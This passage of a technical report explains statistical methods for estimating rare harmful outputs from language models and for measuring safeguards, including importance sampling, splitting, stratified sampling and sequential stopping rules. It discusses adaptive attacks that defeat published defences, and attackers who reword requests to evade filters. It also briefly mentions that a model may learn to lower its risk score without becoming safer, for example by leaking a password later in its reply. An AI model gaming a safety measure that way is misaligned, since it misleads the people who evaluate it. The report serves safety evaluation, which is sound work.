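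The method trains a copy of the model to produce the token more often, with a penalty for departing from the original model. The penalty increases when the effective sample size falls below a target. When the penalty was too small, the copy concentrated on a few ways of producing the token and the estimates came out far too low. Model B in the example fails in the same way.

The researchers tested the method on 50-token replies from GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, using tokens with probabilities between 1 and 10 in 100 million. With the adjusted penalty, about 1,100 replies were enough for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true value, while plain sampling would have needed about 92 million. Counting the work of training the copy, the method was about 950 times more efficient than plain sampling.

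Training uses more computation than it saves when events are more common. For one three-word sequence with a probability of about 1 in 10,000, the method needed 256 replies instead of 29,000, but more than twice as much computation in total. For similar sequences, training saved as much computation as it used at a probability of around 3 to 4 in 100,000, although this figure would differ for other models and events.

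Yang and colleagues also compared their method with the one in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026). That method starts with a complete text, cuts it at a random point and has the model rewrite the rest. It then accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favours unusual texts, and repeats the process. Dorman and colleagues used it to estimate how often a small model trained on children's stories would write something very hard to read. In the token test, their method was accurate for moderately common events but found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

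### Estimating over prompts instead of replies

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a different source of randomness, the choice of prompt. They drew prompts at random from a defined distribution, had the model always choose its most probable next token, and estimated how often that token would be a particular rare one.

Two of the four methods use importance sampling. One treats each position in the prompt separately and makes tokens more likely if they tend to push the model towards the target. The other takes a random walk through possible prompts, changing one token at a time and favouring changes that bring the model closer to producing the target. Both then reweight the prompts to match the original distribution.

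The other two methods extrapolate from ordinary prompts without searching for a prompt that produces the harmful output. The better one records the model's internal activations, splits each record into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 records into 4.3 billion combinations, but it assumes the two parts are independent.

Wu and Hilton tested all four methods on three small models with eight kinds of prompt. For each combination, they chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each method could run the model 65,536 times. They measured the reference rates on 4.3 billion random prompts. Both importance sampling methods beat both extrapolation methods. Plain sampling at this budget would almost always find nothing, so the gain over it is hard to express as a number of samples saved.

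Importance sampling depends on finding at least one prompt that produces the target, which may be impossible. Wu and Hilton describe a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code calculated from its input. Nobody could find an input that gives a chosen code, but the code's probability is easy to estimate because the codes behave as if random. Wu and Hilton see this as a reason to keep developing extrapolation methods, even though importance sampling performed best in their test.

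### Splitting one rare event into several common ones

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) applied another approach to the same test. Multilevel splitting divides a rare event into stages that are each common enough to measure, then multiplies their probabilities. If there are five stages, and each has a 10% chance of being reached from the one before, the chance of reaching the last is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

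The method works on the model's internal activations:

1. Fit a statistical distribution to activations from ordinary prompts and draw a set of points from it.
2. Score each point by how close the target token is to being the model's top choice.
3. Discard the low-scoring points, copy the others and move the copies at random without letting them fall below the current threshold.
4. Raise the threshold and repeat until the target token is the top choice.
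5. Multiply together the shares of points that survived each stage.

The result is only as good as the fitted distribution. Parulekar and Liu trace some severe underestimates to a poor fit in its tails.

Parulekar and Liu also scored the methods differently. Wu and Hilton had used a loss of x − ln x − 1, where x is the true rate divided by the estimate. This loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, which a tester would not normally know. Parulekar and Liu's loss is finite at zero, so it needs no such adjustment, and it lets the user choose how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

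With their loss, Wu and Hilton's importance sampling methods did much worse, because they often returned zero for the rarest tokens. When the loss penalized underestimates and overestimates about equally, splitting did best on two of the three models and tied with the better extrapolation method on the third. When it penalized underestimates more, that extrapolation method did best, because it tends to overestimate.

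A developer who only wants to avoid missing a danger might accept that bias, but it is less acceptable when measuring a safeguard. The overestimation gets worse as the event gets rarer, so it would inflate the rate with the safeguard more than the higher rate without it and make the safeguard look less effective than it is.

### Splitting promising replies

The Weighted Ensemble method of Liu and colleagues, published in October 2026, splits replies as the model writes them. It samples every token from the original model, so it doesn't need an altered one.

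Suppose a tester starts 100 replies, each with a weight of 0.01. After 20 tokens, 98 have begun to refuse and two have begun to comply. The method puts the refusing and complying replies into separate groups and redraws 50 replies for each group, copying some openings and dropping others. Each group keeps its total weight, so each refusing reply now has a weight of 0.98/50 = 0.0196 and each complying reply has a weight of 0.02/50 = 0.0004. The model then continues all 100. If five complying replies and no refusing replies are harmful, the estimated harm rate is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.2%. In practice, the method regroups the replies at several points.

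The estimate is unbiased however the tester forms the groups, but poorly chosen groups make it less precise. The benefit of copying is also limited, because all 50 complying replies come from two openings. The replies are therefore not independent, and two out of 100 is a rough estimate of how often the model begins to comply.

Liu and colleagues first tested the method on a small story-writing model, with a prompt that led to a toxic story about 1.24 times in 100,000. They compared it with Angell and colleagues' method and with one from *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), which learns to steer partial replies towards the target. They ran each method 40 times, with 14,336 samples per run. The gain in the table is the variance of plain sampling divided by the variance of the method. Liu and colleagues published the gain for their own method,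 and the other values come from the same formula.

| Method | Average estimate per 100,000 | Standard deviation between runs | Gain over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling, calculated | 1.24 | 2.9 | 1 |
| Weighted Ensemble, best grouping | 1.29 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Weighted Ensemble, grouped by toxicity score | 1.86 | 4.8 | 0.4 |
| Weighted Ensemble, random groups | 2.14 | 7.0 | 0.2 |
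| Angell and colleagues' method | 1.67 | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 | 4.3 | 0.5 |

The best version grouped replies by the model's internal activations at first and by toxicity score later. A toxicity score alone worked badly because it is seldom possible to tell how a story will end from its first few words. Even this version only halved the number of samples needed, and its estimates varied between runs by more than the rate itself. The reference rate is also uncertain because it comes from about 13 toxic stories in a million, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 2.1 per 100,000, so small differences between the average estimates mean little.

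Angell and colleagues' method did worse than plain sampling here, although it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples in their own tests. Those tests used a different model, harm and measure of success. Angell and colleagues averaged errors on a logarithmic scale, where an occasional estimate that is far too high has little effect, but such an estimate can dominate the variance. A developer should therefore measure the gain on its own model and harm before relying on a published figure.

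Liu and colleagues also tested the methods on larger models with StrongREJECT requests. For a request about illegal goods, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply 2.5 times in 1,000. With 1,024 samples per run, Weighted Ensemble gave an estimate of 3.1 in 1,000, and Angell and colleagues' method gave 5.7. These estimates are averages over only five runs, and plain sampling is already practical at such rates.

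Weighted Ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes after the test. In another story test, Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for calling a story toxic, which raised the true rate from 4.4 to 28.9 per 100,000. From the original samples, one version of Weighted Ensemble estimated 28.5, while Angell and colleagues' method estimated 12.1. A model altered to produce one kind of harm may rarely produce the kinds that a broader definition adds.

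### Comparing a model with and without a safeguard

To measure a safeguard, a team estimates the harm rate without it, μ₀, and with it, μ₁, and divides the second by the first. If R is this ratio and the two estimates are independent with relative standard errors e₀ and e₁, the standard error of ln R is about

s = √(e₀² + e₁²)

The 95% interval runs from R × e^(−1.96s) to R × e^(1.96s). If the estimated rates are 10 and 5 per million, each with a relative error of 10%, then R is 0.5, s is 0.14, and the interval runs from 0.38 to 0.66, a relative reduction of 34% to 62%.

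For an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the rate, s must be about ln(2)/2.8 = 0.25, so the estimate of each rate needs a relative error of about 17.5%. An altered model as good as model A would need 33 replies per rate to achieve this. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, plain sampling would need about 4.7 million replies per rate, as in a trial with equal arms.

Estimates that are only accurate to within a factor of ten are too imprecise for comparing two rates of harmful outputs. If each estimate is within a factor of ten of the true rate in 95% of runs, the 95% interval for their ratio extends by a factor of about 26 in each direction. An estimated halving would then be compatible with anything from a 98% reduction to a thirteenfold increase.

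If the safeguard is extra training, both the original and the retrained model assign a probability to every reply. The team can therefore draw one set of replies from an altered model and reweight it to estimate each model's harm rate. Some of the chance error cancels in the ratio of the two rates, but both estimates omit any harm that doesn't appear in the sample.

This can make a weak safeguard look excellent. In the example with three replies, suppose the training eliminates blunt harm and leaves subtle harm unchanged. The harm rate falls by 20%, from 10 to 8 per million. A tester who draws 100 replies from model B will usually see only blunt harm, estimate that the rate fell from 2 per million to zero, and conclude that the training removed all harm. To guard against this, the team can make a second altered model from the retrained one and check that both altered models give similar results.

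A filter that reads finished replies is simpler to test. The team draws replies from an altered model and runs the filter on the harmful ones. R is the total weight of the harmful replies the filter lets through, divided by the total weight of all the harmful replies. With an effective sample size of 50 and an R of 10%, the standard error is about 4 percentage points. The calculation is similar to the one used in shadow mode, except that the harmful replies come from an altered model instead of live traffic.

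With many prompts, the team should use the same ones for both rates and average each rate over the prompts before dividing. Averaging each prompt's ratio instead would give a prompt with a harm rate of one in a billion as much influence as one with a rate of 10%. The interval should reflect the choice of prompts as well as the sampling of replies. One way to do this is to repeatedly redraw whole prompts at random from the set, recalculate the ratio each time and see how much it varies.

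### What the estimate describes and what access it needs

All these methods estimate the probability of a harmful output, not of harm to a user, for a given prompt or a stated distribution of prompts. As with other prompt tests, the estimate applies to live traffic only if the prompts are representative of it, and any grader errors affect the estimate. Angell and colleagues tested only single messages, and extending their method to whole conversations would require a simulated user.

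Calculating the weights requires the probability of each reply under both the original and the altered model, and building the altered model usually requires the original's internal parameters. The company that makes the model has access to these probabilities and parameters, but an outside tester who can only send messages and read the replies does not. Weighted Ensemble doesn't need them if it groups replies by harm score, but the tester must still be able to make the model continue a reply from a chosen point. Grouping by score also gave poor results in the story test.

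Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, vary the prompts, so they do not need access to the target model's internals. Their method draws random sets of numbers and turns each set into a prompt using the vocabulary of a separate open model. It then measures how extreme the target model's replies are and applies multilevel splitting, which keeps and modifies the sets that led to the most extreme replies.

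Eshra and colleagues tested this on 10 open models, and also on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which outsiders can use only by sending prompts. On those two, they measured excessively long output, which wastes computing power, and needed as few as 200 prompts for an estimate. They present the resulting probabilities as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use, because the prompts are artificial strings of tokens.

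## Oversampling dangerous cases and weighting back to real use

The importance sampling methods described so far mostly change how a model replies to a given prompt. A team can also change which prompts it tests. Adversarial upweighting includes dangerous inputs, or high-risk users, in a test more often than they occur in real use. The result describes real use only if the team knows how much these cases were oversampled and corrects for it.

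Social media companies have used this method for years. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) explains how YouTube estimates the share of videos that break its rules. Random samples often contained none of the rarer kinds of violation, so YouTube gives reviewers more of the videos that a classifier scores as risky, then weights the results to match the site as a whole.

### Dividing traffic by risk

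The simplest version is stratified sampling. The team uses a classifier to divide interactions into groups by estimated risk and labels a random sample from each group. If a group makes up a share W of traffic, and k of its n labelled interactions are harmful, the estimated harm rate for all traffic is

Σ W × k/n

where the sum runs over the groups. If p is the true harm rate in a group, the variance of the estimate is

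Σ W² × p(1 − p)/n

Suppose a classifier picks out the riskiest 0.1% of traffic, and 5% of those interactions are harmful, compared with 1 in a million of the rest. The overall harm rate is 0.001 × 0.05 + 0.999 × 0.000001, or 51 per million.

The team now has to divide its labels between the two groups. One more label in a group lowers the variance by about W² × p(1 − p)/n², so the best division makes this quantity equal in every group. That happens when each group's n is proportional to

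W × √[p(1 − p)]

This rule is called Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934. With N labels in total, it gives a variance of (Σ W√[p(1 − p)])²/N.

In the example, W√[p(1 − p)] is 0.000218 for the risky group and 0.000999 for the rest, so the risky group should get 18% of the labels, about 180 times its share of traffic. With that split, the variance of the estimate is 0.001217²/N, or 1.48 × 10⁻⁶/N. An estimate from a random sample of the same size has a variance of 51 × 10⁻⁶/N, about 34 times as large.

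The gain depends heavily on how much harm occurs outside the risky group.

| Harm rate in the rest of traffic | Share of all harm that occurs there | Share of labels for the risky group | Reduction in variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 1,050-fold |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.2% | 41% | 176-fold |
| 1 in a million | 2% | 18% | 34-fold |
| 1 in 100,000 | 17% | 6% | 5-fold |
| 1 in 10,000 | 67% | 2% | 1.4-fold |

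If a fraction b of all harm occurs in traffic the classifier marks as safe, oversampling the flagged traffic can reduce the variance by a factor of at most about 1/b, no matter how the labels are divided between the two groups. A classifier that misses 17% of the harm therefore limits the reduction to about sixfold, no matter how dangerous the cases it flags are.

Stratified sampling reduces the number of labels needed, but not the amount of traffic. For a relative error of 10%, the team in the example needs about 57,000 labels instead of 2 million. But about 10,200 of those labels are for risky interactions, and a service needs about 10 million interactions to get that many risky ones. ChatGPT handles 10 million interactions in about six minutes, while a small service may already be labelling every risky interaction it has.

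### Harm in the traffic that looks safe

Even with enough traffic, the 34-fold gain is hard to achieve. Of the 57,000 labels, about 46,700 go to ordinary traffic, where the expected number of harmful interactions is 0.05, so about 95% of such samples contain none. The usual formula then treats the rate in ordinary traffic as exactly zero, and the team reports 50 per million with a relative error of about 4%, although the true error is 10%. By the rule of three, ordinary traffic could still contain up to 64 harmful interactions per million, more than the whole estimate. Lowering that bound to 5 per million would take 600,000 labels on ordinary traffic and shrink the saving over plain sampling to about threefold.

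YouTube has a milder version of this problem. In one of Liu's examples, samples contain an average of 6.7 violations from the low-risk group. About a third of samples contain five or fewer, and in those samples the calculated standard error is at least 9% too small. Labelling less of the low-risk group makes this worse. Liu recommends using confidence intervals that allow for small counts, and limiting the largest weights by drawing 10% to 50% of the sample in proportion to real use.

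Labelling errors in ordinary traffic can also greatly distort the estimate. Wrongly labelling one harmless interaction among the 46,700 as harmful would raise the estimate by 21 per million, or about 40%. A labeller with a false positive rate of 0.1% would make about 47 such errors.

Neyman's rule requires the harm rates the team is trying to estimate. *Political Discussion is Abundant in Non-political Subreddits (and Less Toxic)* (2021), which estimated how many Reddit comments were political, notes this difficulty. In practice, a rough guess is good enough. If the team in the example planned for a rate of 1 in a million in ordinary traffic and the true rate was 1 in 100,000, the variance would be only 9% higher than with the best allocation. Being overconfident that the harm is in the risky group can increase the variance far more. If the team spent 99% of its labels on that group, the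 variance would be 17 times that of a plain random sample.

A poor classifier need not bias the result. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) points out that a bad classifier makes the estimate less precise, but people still decide whether each sampled comment breaks the rules. Avoiding bias also requires every interaction to have some chance of being sampled. Meta samples views at a higher rate when the context suggests certain kinds of violation, but it does not sample every part of Facebook and Instagram for every kind of violation. Weighting cannot recover violations in the parts it leaves out.

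Pinterest avoids such gaps by adding a small constant to every item's risk score. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the system, which Pinterest has run daily for more than a year. An item's chance of selection is proportional to

views × (risk score + constant)

and a language model labels the selected items. The labeller may make more mistakes on risky content than on ordinary content, so Pinterest measures its error rates on items drawn by the same scheme. If the estimated rate jumps, the system relabels the sample and sends the items with the most influence on the estimate to human experts.

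A team can also learn where failures occur instead of relying on an existing classifier. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested three language models on school mathematics problems, generating about 100,000 versions of each problem by changing names and numbers. On one problem, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, involved a single value, the fraction 2/7. Their method repeatedly samples versions of a problem, each time favouring values that produced failures, then weights the results to correct for this shift. It needed up to 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling.

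That gain is the best case, and it was much smaller for some models and problems. Kim and colleagues also left out combinations with too few observed failures, which are the ones closest to a one-in-a-million harm. They knew exactly how common each version of a problem was because they had generated all the versions, whereas a developer has to estimate how common each kind of real request is.

### Why an unweighted test cannot give prevented harm

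To measure a safeguard, the team estimates each group's harm rate with and without it. The harm prevented per interaction is

Σ W × (rate without safeguard − rate with safeguard)

If the safeguard halves harm in the risky group and changes nothing else, it prevents 25 of the 51 harms per million interactions. Detecting that reduction within the risky group takes only about 900 labels per arm, because 5% of those interactions are harmful without the safeguard. But the team still needs the weights to convert the 50% reduction into a number of harms prevented. If the harm rate in ordinary traffic were 1 in 10,000, the same safeguard would prevent only 17% of all harms.

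An unweighted test result depends on the mix of prompts the designers chose. Suppose half the prompts ask bluntly for something dangerous, half ask obliquely, and a model gives harmful answers to 40% of each. A safeguard lowers this to 4% for blunt requests and 36% for oblique ones, so the test shows a 50% relative reduction in harmful answers. In real use, the reduction is 82% if nine in ten dangerous requests are blunt and 18% if nine in ten are oblique. To calculate the number of harms prevented, testers would also need to know how often people make dangerous requests.

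The way developers collect difficult prompts can exaggerate progress further. Suppose an old model and a new one are equally unsafe, and each always fails on its own random 1% of requests. If a developer builds a test from the old model's failures, the old model fails on every prompt and the new one on 1% of them. Measured failures fall by 99%, although the new model is no safer in use. Real models share many weaknesses, so the distortion is normally smaller, but it favours whichever model did not supply the prompts.

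OpenAI's October 2025 update shows how far the two kinds of result can differ. In the table, a failure is a reply that did not meet the company's standards. The failure figures are calculated from OpenAI's scores on more than 1,000 difficult conversations per topic. Because those scores are rounded, two of the test reductions are a percentage point lower than those given earlier.

| Topic | Failures on the difficult test, before and after | Reduction on the test | Estimated reduction in live traffic |
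|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 3% | 94% | about 80% |

For psychosis and mania, 11% of failures remained on the test, compared with 35% in live traffic. For emotional reliance, 6% remained on the test and 20% in live traffic. In both cases, a developer who applied the test's reduction to live traffic would have underestimated the remaining failures about threefold.

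A different mix of cases could explain the gap. If half of the live failures on psychosis and mania resembled the test and fell by 89%, a 41% fall in the other half would give 65% overall. OpenAI did not publish the data needed to check this. It warned that it had chosen test conversations that were highly likely to produce bad replies, and that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

The close match for self-harm may be a coincidence. The test compares two versions of the model, but OpenAI attributes the 65% fall seen in live traffic to additional safeguards as well as the improved model. The live comparison is with the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August, and OpenAI does not describe a control arm that ran at the same time, so changes in users or their questions could account for some of the difference in any of the three topics.

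### Forecasting the worst queries from a small sample

Weighting cannot correct for a dangerous query so rare that the sample contains nothing like it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such queries with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

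For each query in a small test set, the researchers measure the probability p of a harmful reply, which they call its elicitation probability. They convert it to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. If the points lie close to a straight line, they extend it to rarer queries.

On this line, the logarithm of p shrinks toward zero by a constant factor each time the number of queries rises tenfold. For example, if the top 1 in 100 queries have at least a 10⁻⁵ chance of producing a harmful reply and the top 1 in 1,000 have at least a 10⁻³ chance, the exponent has gone from −5 to −3, a factor of 0.6. Two more tenfold increases bring it to −1.8 and then −1.08, so the predicted chance is about 1.6% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 8% for the worst of 100,000.

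The researchers also forecast the chance of at least one harmful reply when the model answers every query once. That chance can be high even if no single query is very dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 50,000 chance of a harmful reply, the chance of at least one is 86%.

The forecast assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as real queries, that users do not adapt their queries to the model, and that the fitted line continues beyond the data. Jones and colleagues made the first two true by design. They had a version of Claude generate 100,000 requests for instructions for each of 19 chemical and biological substances, then used up to 1,000 of them to forecast the worst result among as many as 90,000. In most tests, they calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because measuring how often a model gives any harmful answer requires many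 replies to each query.

Straight-line forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes and models, this fell to 72%, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores increased the average error to 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the worst query 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line, and an underestimate is the more dangerous mistake before a release.

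Developers can use these forecasts to see when a failure is likely to appear at scale, but the forecasts are too imprecise to measure the effect of most safeguards, because halving a probability changes it by only 0.3 orders of magnitude. A safeguard could also fix the worst query and leave total harm almost unchanged.

Angell and colleagues replaced the single harmful sentence with their importance sampling estimates, which cover any reply that a grader considers harmful. They pooled all their rewordings of the 309 requests, used 30% to make the forecast and checked it on the other 70%. The predictions were close, but the split was random, so rewordings of nearly every request appeared in both sets. The test set was also little more than twice the size of the set used for the forecast, so the test involved much less extrapolation than the original.

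The method did badly on real prompts. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to WildChat prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen to show a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050, and the forecast was about 60 times too low.

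A small sample can miss an entire kind of input, and the line then describes only the common kinds. Schwarzer and Niekum studied this with a game in which a model must keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a sample of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none, while a set of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. No method of drawing the line can provide information about attacks missing from the sample.

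Schwarzer and Niekum's solution is to fine-tune the model so that its worst failures lie close to the line. This reduced the squared forecast error in the password game about 60-fold. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version that barely altered the model reduced the error about threefold. The training requires examples of the rare inputs, so it does not protect against kinds of attack the developer has not thought of. They also warn that a model may learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for instance by leaking the password later in its reply.

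### High-risk patients, deliberate infection and simulated traffic

Medical researchers often increase the number of events in a trial by enrolling people at high risk, a design called enrichment. The Breast Cancer Prevention Trial, reported in 1998, tested whether the drug tamoxifen prevents breast cancer. It enrolled 13,388 women at raised risk because of their age, medical history or other factors, typically with at least a 1.66% chance of invasive breast cancer within five years. There were 175 invasive breast cancers in the placebo arm and 89 in the tamoxifen arm, a relative reduction of 49%.

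That percentage does not translate into the same benefit for all women. Halving a five-year risk of 1.66% prevents about 8 cancers per 1,000 women, while halving a risk of 0.4% prevents 2. Tamoxifen also raised the number of cancers of the womb lining from 15 to 36, and that risk does not shrink in proportion to a woman's risk of breast cancer. A test of an AI safeguard that is enriched with dangerous cases can mislead in the same way. Most users make only harmless requests, but the test contains few of these, so it provides little evidence of how often a filter blocks them.

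Challenge trials go further by deliberately infecting volunteers. A trial of the cholera vaccine Vaxchora gave people either the vaccine or a placebo, then exposed them to cholera bacteria. Of the 66 people who received the placebo, 39 developed moderate or severe diarrhoea, compared with 2 of the 35 infected ten days after vaccination, a reduction of 90%. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the vaccine for travellers in 2016, largely on this evidence. If two travellers in a million caught cholera, a field trial would need more than 5 million people per arm to detect a 90% reduction.

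A challenge trial raises the base rate to a level the researchers choose, so it can estimate a relative reduction but not the number of cases a vaccine will prevent. The relative reduction may also differ from the one in ordinary life. In an Oxford challenge trial of a typhoid vaccine, 24 of 31 unvaccinated volunteers developed typhoid, compared with 13 of 37 vaccinated volunteers, a reduction of 55%. A later field trial among about 20,000 children in Nepal found 38 cases without the vaccine and 7 with it, a reduction of 82%. The Oxford researchers had counted people with bacteria in their blood even if they had no fever. When they counted only fever followed by a positive blood test, which is closer to how doctors find cases in the field, the reduction was 87%.

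RAND estimated that driverless cars would need to drive 11 billion miles to show a 20% improvement on human drivers. That would take 100 cars about 500 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. In 2023, Shuo Feng and colleagues at the University of Michigan described a faster method in the journal *Nature*. They trained the simulated cars around the vehicle under test to make dangerous manoeuvres, such as cutting in sharply, when a crash was possible, and to drive normally at other times. They then weighted each crash according to how likely those manoeuvres were in ordinary traffic. The method estimated crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than simulating ordinary driving.

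The weights came from a model of human driving built on records of real traffic, and the estimated crash rate is only as accurate as that model. Chatbot developers have records too, but language varies in many more ways than the movements of nearby cars, and some chatbot users try to make safety systems fail, which other drivers seldom do.

### When attackers adapt to the safeguard

A group's weight is its share of real traffic, and a safeguard can change that share. Suppose that in every million interactions, 1,000 are simple attempts to get dangerous instructions and 10 use a more elaborate disguise. Without a safeguard, 5% of the simple attempts and 10% of the disguised ones succeed, producing 51 harmful replies. A new filter lowers the success rate of the simple attempts to 0.5% but doesn't affect the disguised ones. With the old weights, the team predicts 6 harmful replies, a reduction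 of 88%.

The prediction fails if people whom the filter blocks change their approach.

| Share of simple attempts that switch to the disguise | Harmful replies per million interactions | Change from 51 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 88% fewer |
| 10% | 15.5 | 70% fewer |
| 50% | 53.5 | 5% more |

Every success rate in the test was correct, but the weights were wrong. A larger test would not have corrected them, because the new mix of attempts arose only once the filter was in place. In the last row, disguised attempts have become 51 times as common.

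Risk groups also become less reliable when attackers adapt. Liu warns that people who upload forbidden videos may shift to ones that YouTube's classifiers score as safe. Harm then moves into the group that the team samples least, where the rate estimated from old data is close to zero. Using recent data and always including some randomly chosen items reduces the problem, but the estimate still lags behind changes in attackers' behavior.

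Published defences often look much better before attackers adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 language model defences with methods tuned to each one. The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero, but the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. These are success rates for determined experts, but it would be a mistake to weight them by the current share of such experts among users, because one person can publish a working attack for everyone else to copy.

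A randomised field trial captures some of this adaptation, because attackers in the treated arm respond to the safeguard, but it can still miss a lot. An attacker may need weeks to find a new method, and someone with several accounts may have access to both arms. Attackers may also put little effort into defeating a safeguard in a small trial, because they gain more from defeating one that protects every user.

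Weights are more reliable when nobody is trying to defeat the safeguard. A person in a mental health crisis may write differently after seeing a crisis prompt, but is unlikely to search for wording that makes the model reply badly. For deliberate misuse, a developer can calculate how much harm is prevented under several assumptions about how many attackers switch, as in the table. The developer can also separately measure how many attempts or hours of expert work it takes to defeat the safeguard.

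## Monitoring a rollout and deciding when to stop

A field trial of a safeguard against a rare harm can last for weeks, and few teams will wait until it ends to check the counts. They want to withdraw a harmful safeguard, or give everyone an effective one, as soon as possible. But each look at the data is another chance to mistake random variation for an effect.

### Why repeated looks mislead

Suppose a team tests a safeguard that has no effect, using a 5% significance level, and stops as soon as a result is significant. The chance of a false positive is 5% if the team looks at the data only once, at the end, but about 14% if it takes five equally spaced looks. The difference between the arms drifts up and down as events come in, and the team stops the first time it crosses the threshold, even if it would later have fallen back. Five independent tests would give at least one false positive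 23% of the time; the chance is lower here because each look reuses the data from the earlier ones.

The statistician Klim McPherson calculated that ten looks at the data raise the false-positive rate to nearly 20%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. A table in University of Washington lecture notes (2023) gives about 25% for twenty looks and 100% for an unlimited number. A team that watches a live dashboard and stops when the numbers look good is close to the unlimited case.

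### Spending the false positive rate

Group-sequential designs allow a fixed number of looks at the data, each with a threshold stricter than the overall false-positive rate. Stuart Pocock's 1977 rule uses the same threshold every time. For three looks and an overall rate of 5%, that threshold is 2.21%, according to the textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis*. Dividing 5% by three would give 1.67%, which is stricter than necessary because each test reuses the data from earlier looks, as *Sequential methods and trial protocols* explains.

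Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a different rule in 1979, with a very strict threshold at first and one close to 5% at the end. Later statisticians turned such rules into spending functions, which set how much of the false positive rate a trial may use by the time it has collected a share t of its planned events. For a total of 2.5%, the O'Brien-Fleming version is

spent(t) = 2 × [1 − Φ(2.24/√t)]

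where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The function gives 0.01% after a third of the events, 0.6% after two thirds and 2.5% at the end. It works for any t, so the team can move a look if a holiday intervenes, as long as the results so far play no part in the decision.

The event-driven trial described earlier needed 72 affected users to detect a halving of the harm. The schedule below has analyses after 25, 50 and 75 affected users. It splits the 5% false-positive rate equally between wrongly concluding that the safeguard works and wrongly concluding that it does harm, using the O'Brien-Fleming function for the first and Pocock's rule for the second. The limits come from the same coin-toss calculation as the exact test.

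| Affected users in both arms | Conclude that it works if the treated arm has at most | Conclude that it does harm if the treated arm has at least |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3 | 19 |
| 50 | 15 | 34 |
| 75 | 28 | 48 |

If the safeguard halves the harm, the trial has about a 1.5% chance of stopping for benefit at the first look, 37% by the second and 81% by the end. The two extra looks raise the maximum number of affected users from 72 to 75, but in this case the trial collects only 65 on average. If the safeguard removed 80% of the harm, the trial would stop at the first look 38% of the time and almost always by the second.

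### Stopping for benefit, for harm and for futility

The limits differ in strictness because the mistakes have different consequences. A team that stops too soon for benefit gives everyone a safeguard that may do nothing, and it is unlikely to run the trial again. It also misses any effects that take longer to appear. Attackers may need weeks to find a way around a filter, so a trial of a safeguard against deliberate misuse should have a minimum duration as well as a stopping limit.

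Withdrawing a harmful safeguard is more urgent than adopting a helpful one, and a mistaken withdrawal is easier to reverse. If the safeguard doubles the harm, a trial on this schedule has a 22% chance of stopping at the first look and a 51% chance of stopping by the second. Using Pocock's rule for benefit too would let the trial stop equally early when the safeguard helps, but would reduce the power to detect a halving of the harm from 81% to about 76%.

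A rollout may also cause harm that the main outcome doesn't count. The trial of heart drugs that suppressed extra beats but killed patients could stop early, in April 1989, because its safety board was tracking deaths. A team testing a crisis prompt would need separate limits for side effects such as users leaving the conversation after seeing the prompt.

A trial can also reach a point where it has little chance of giving a useful answer. Suppose that 23 of the first 50 affected users are in the treated arm. The trial can then stay within the final limit of 28 only if at most five of the next 25 are in that arm, and the chance of that is only 11% even if the safeguard halves the harm. Stopping at 23 or more reduces power by about 0.3 percentage points and ends 76% of trials of a useless safeguard by the second look. Stopping for futility does not show that the safeguard is useless, since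 its effect may be too small for the trial to detect. The other common reason a trial fails to give a useful answer is a base rate so low that it reaches its maximum duration with too few events.

### Why early stopping exaggerates the benefit

A trial on this schedule can stop for benefit at the first look only if the split is 3 to 22 or better. The estimated reduction will then be at least 86%, even if the true reduction is 50%. At the second look, the split must be 15 to 35 or better, an estimated reduction of at least 57%. If the true reduction is 50%, the average estimate from trials that stop at the second look is about 64%.

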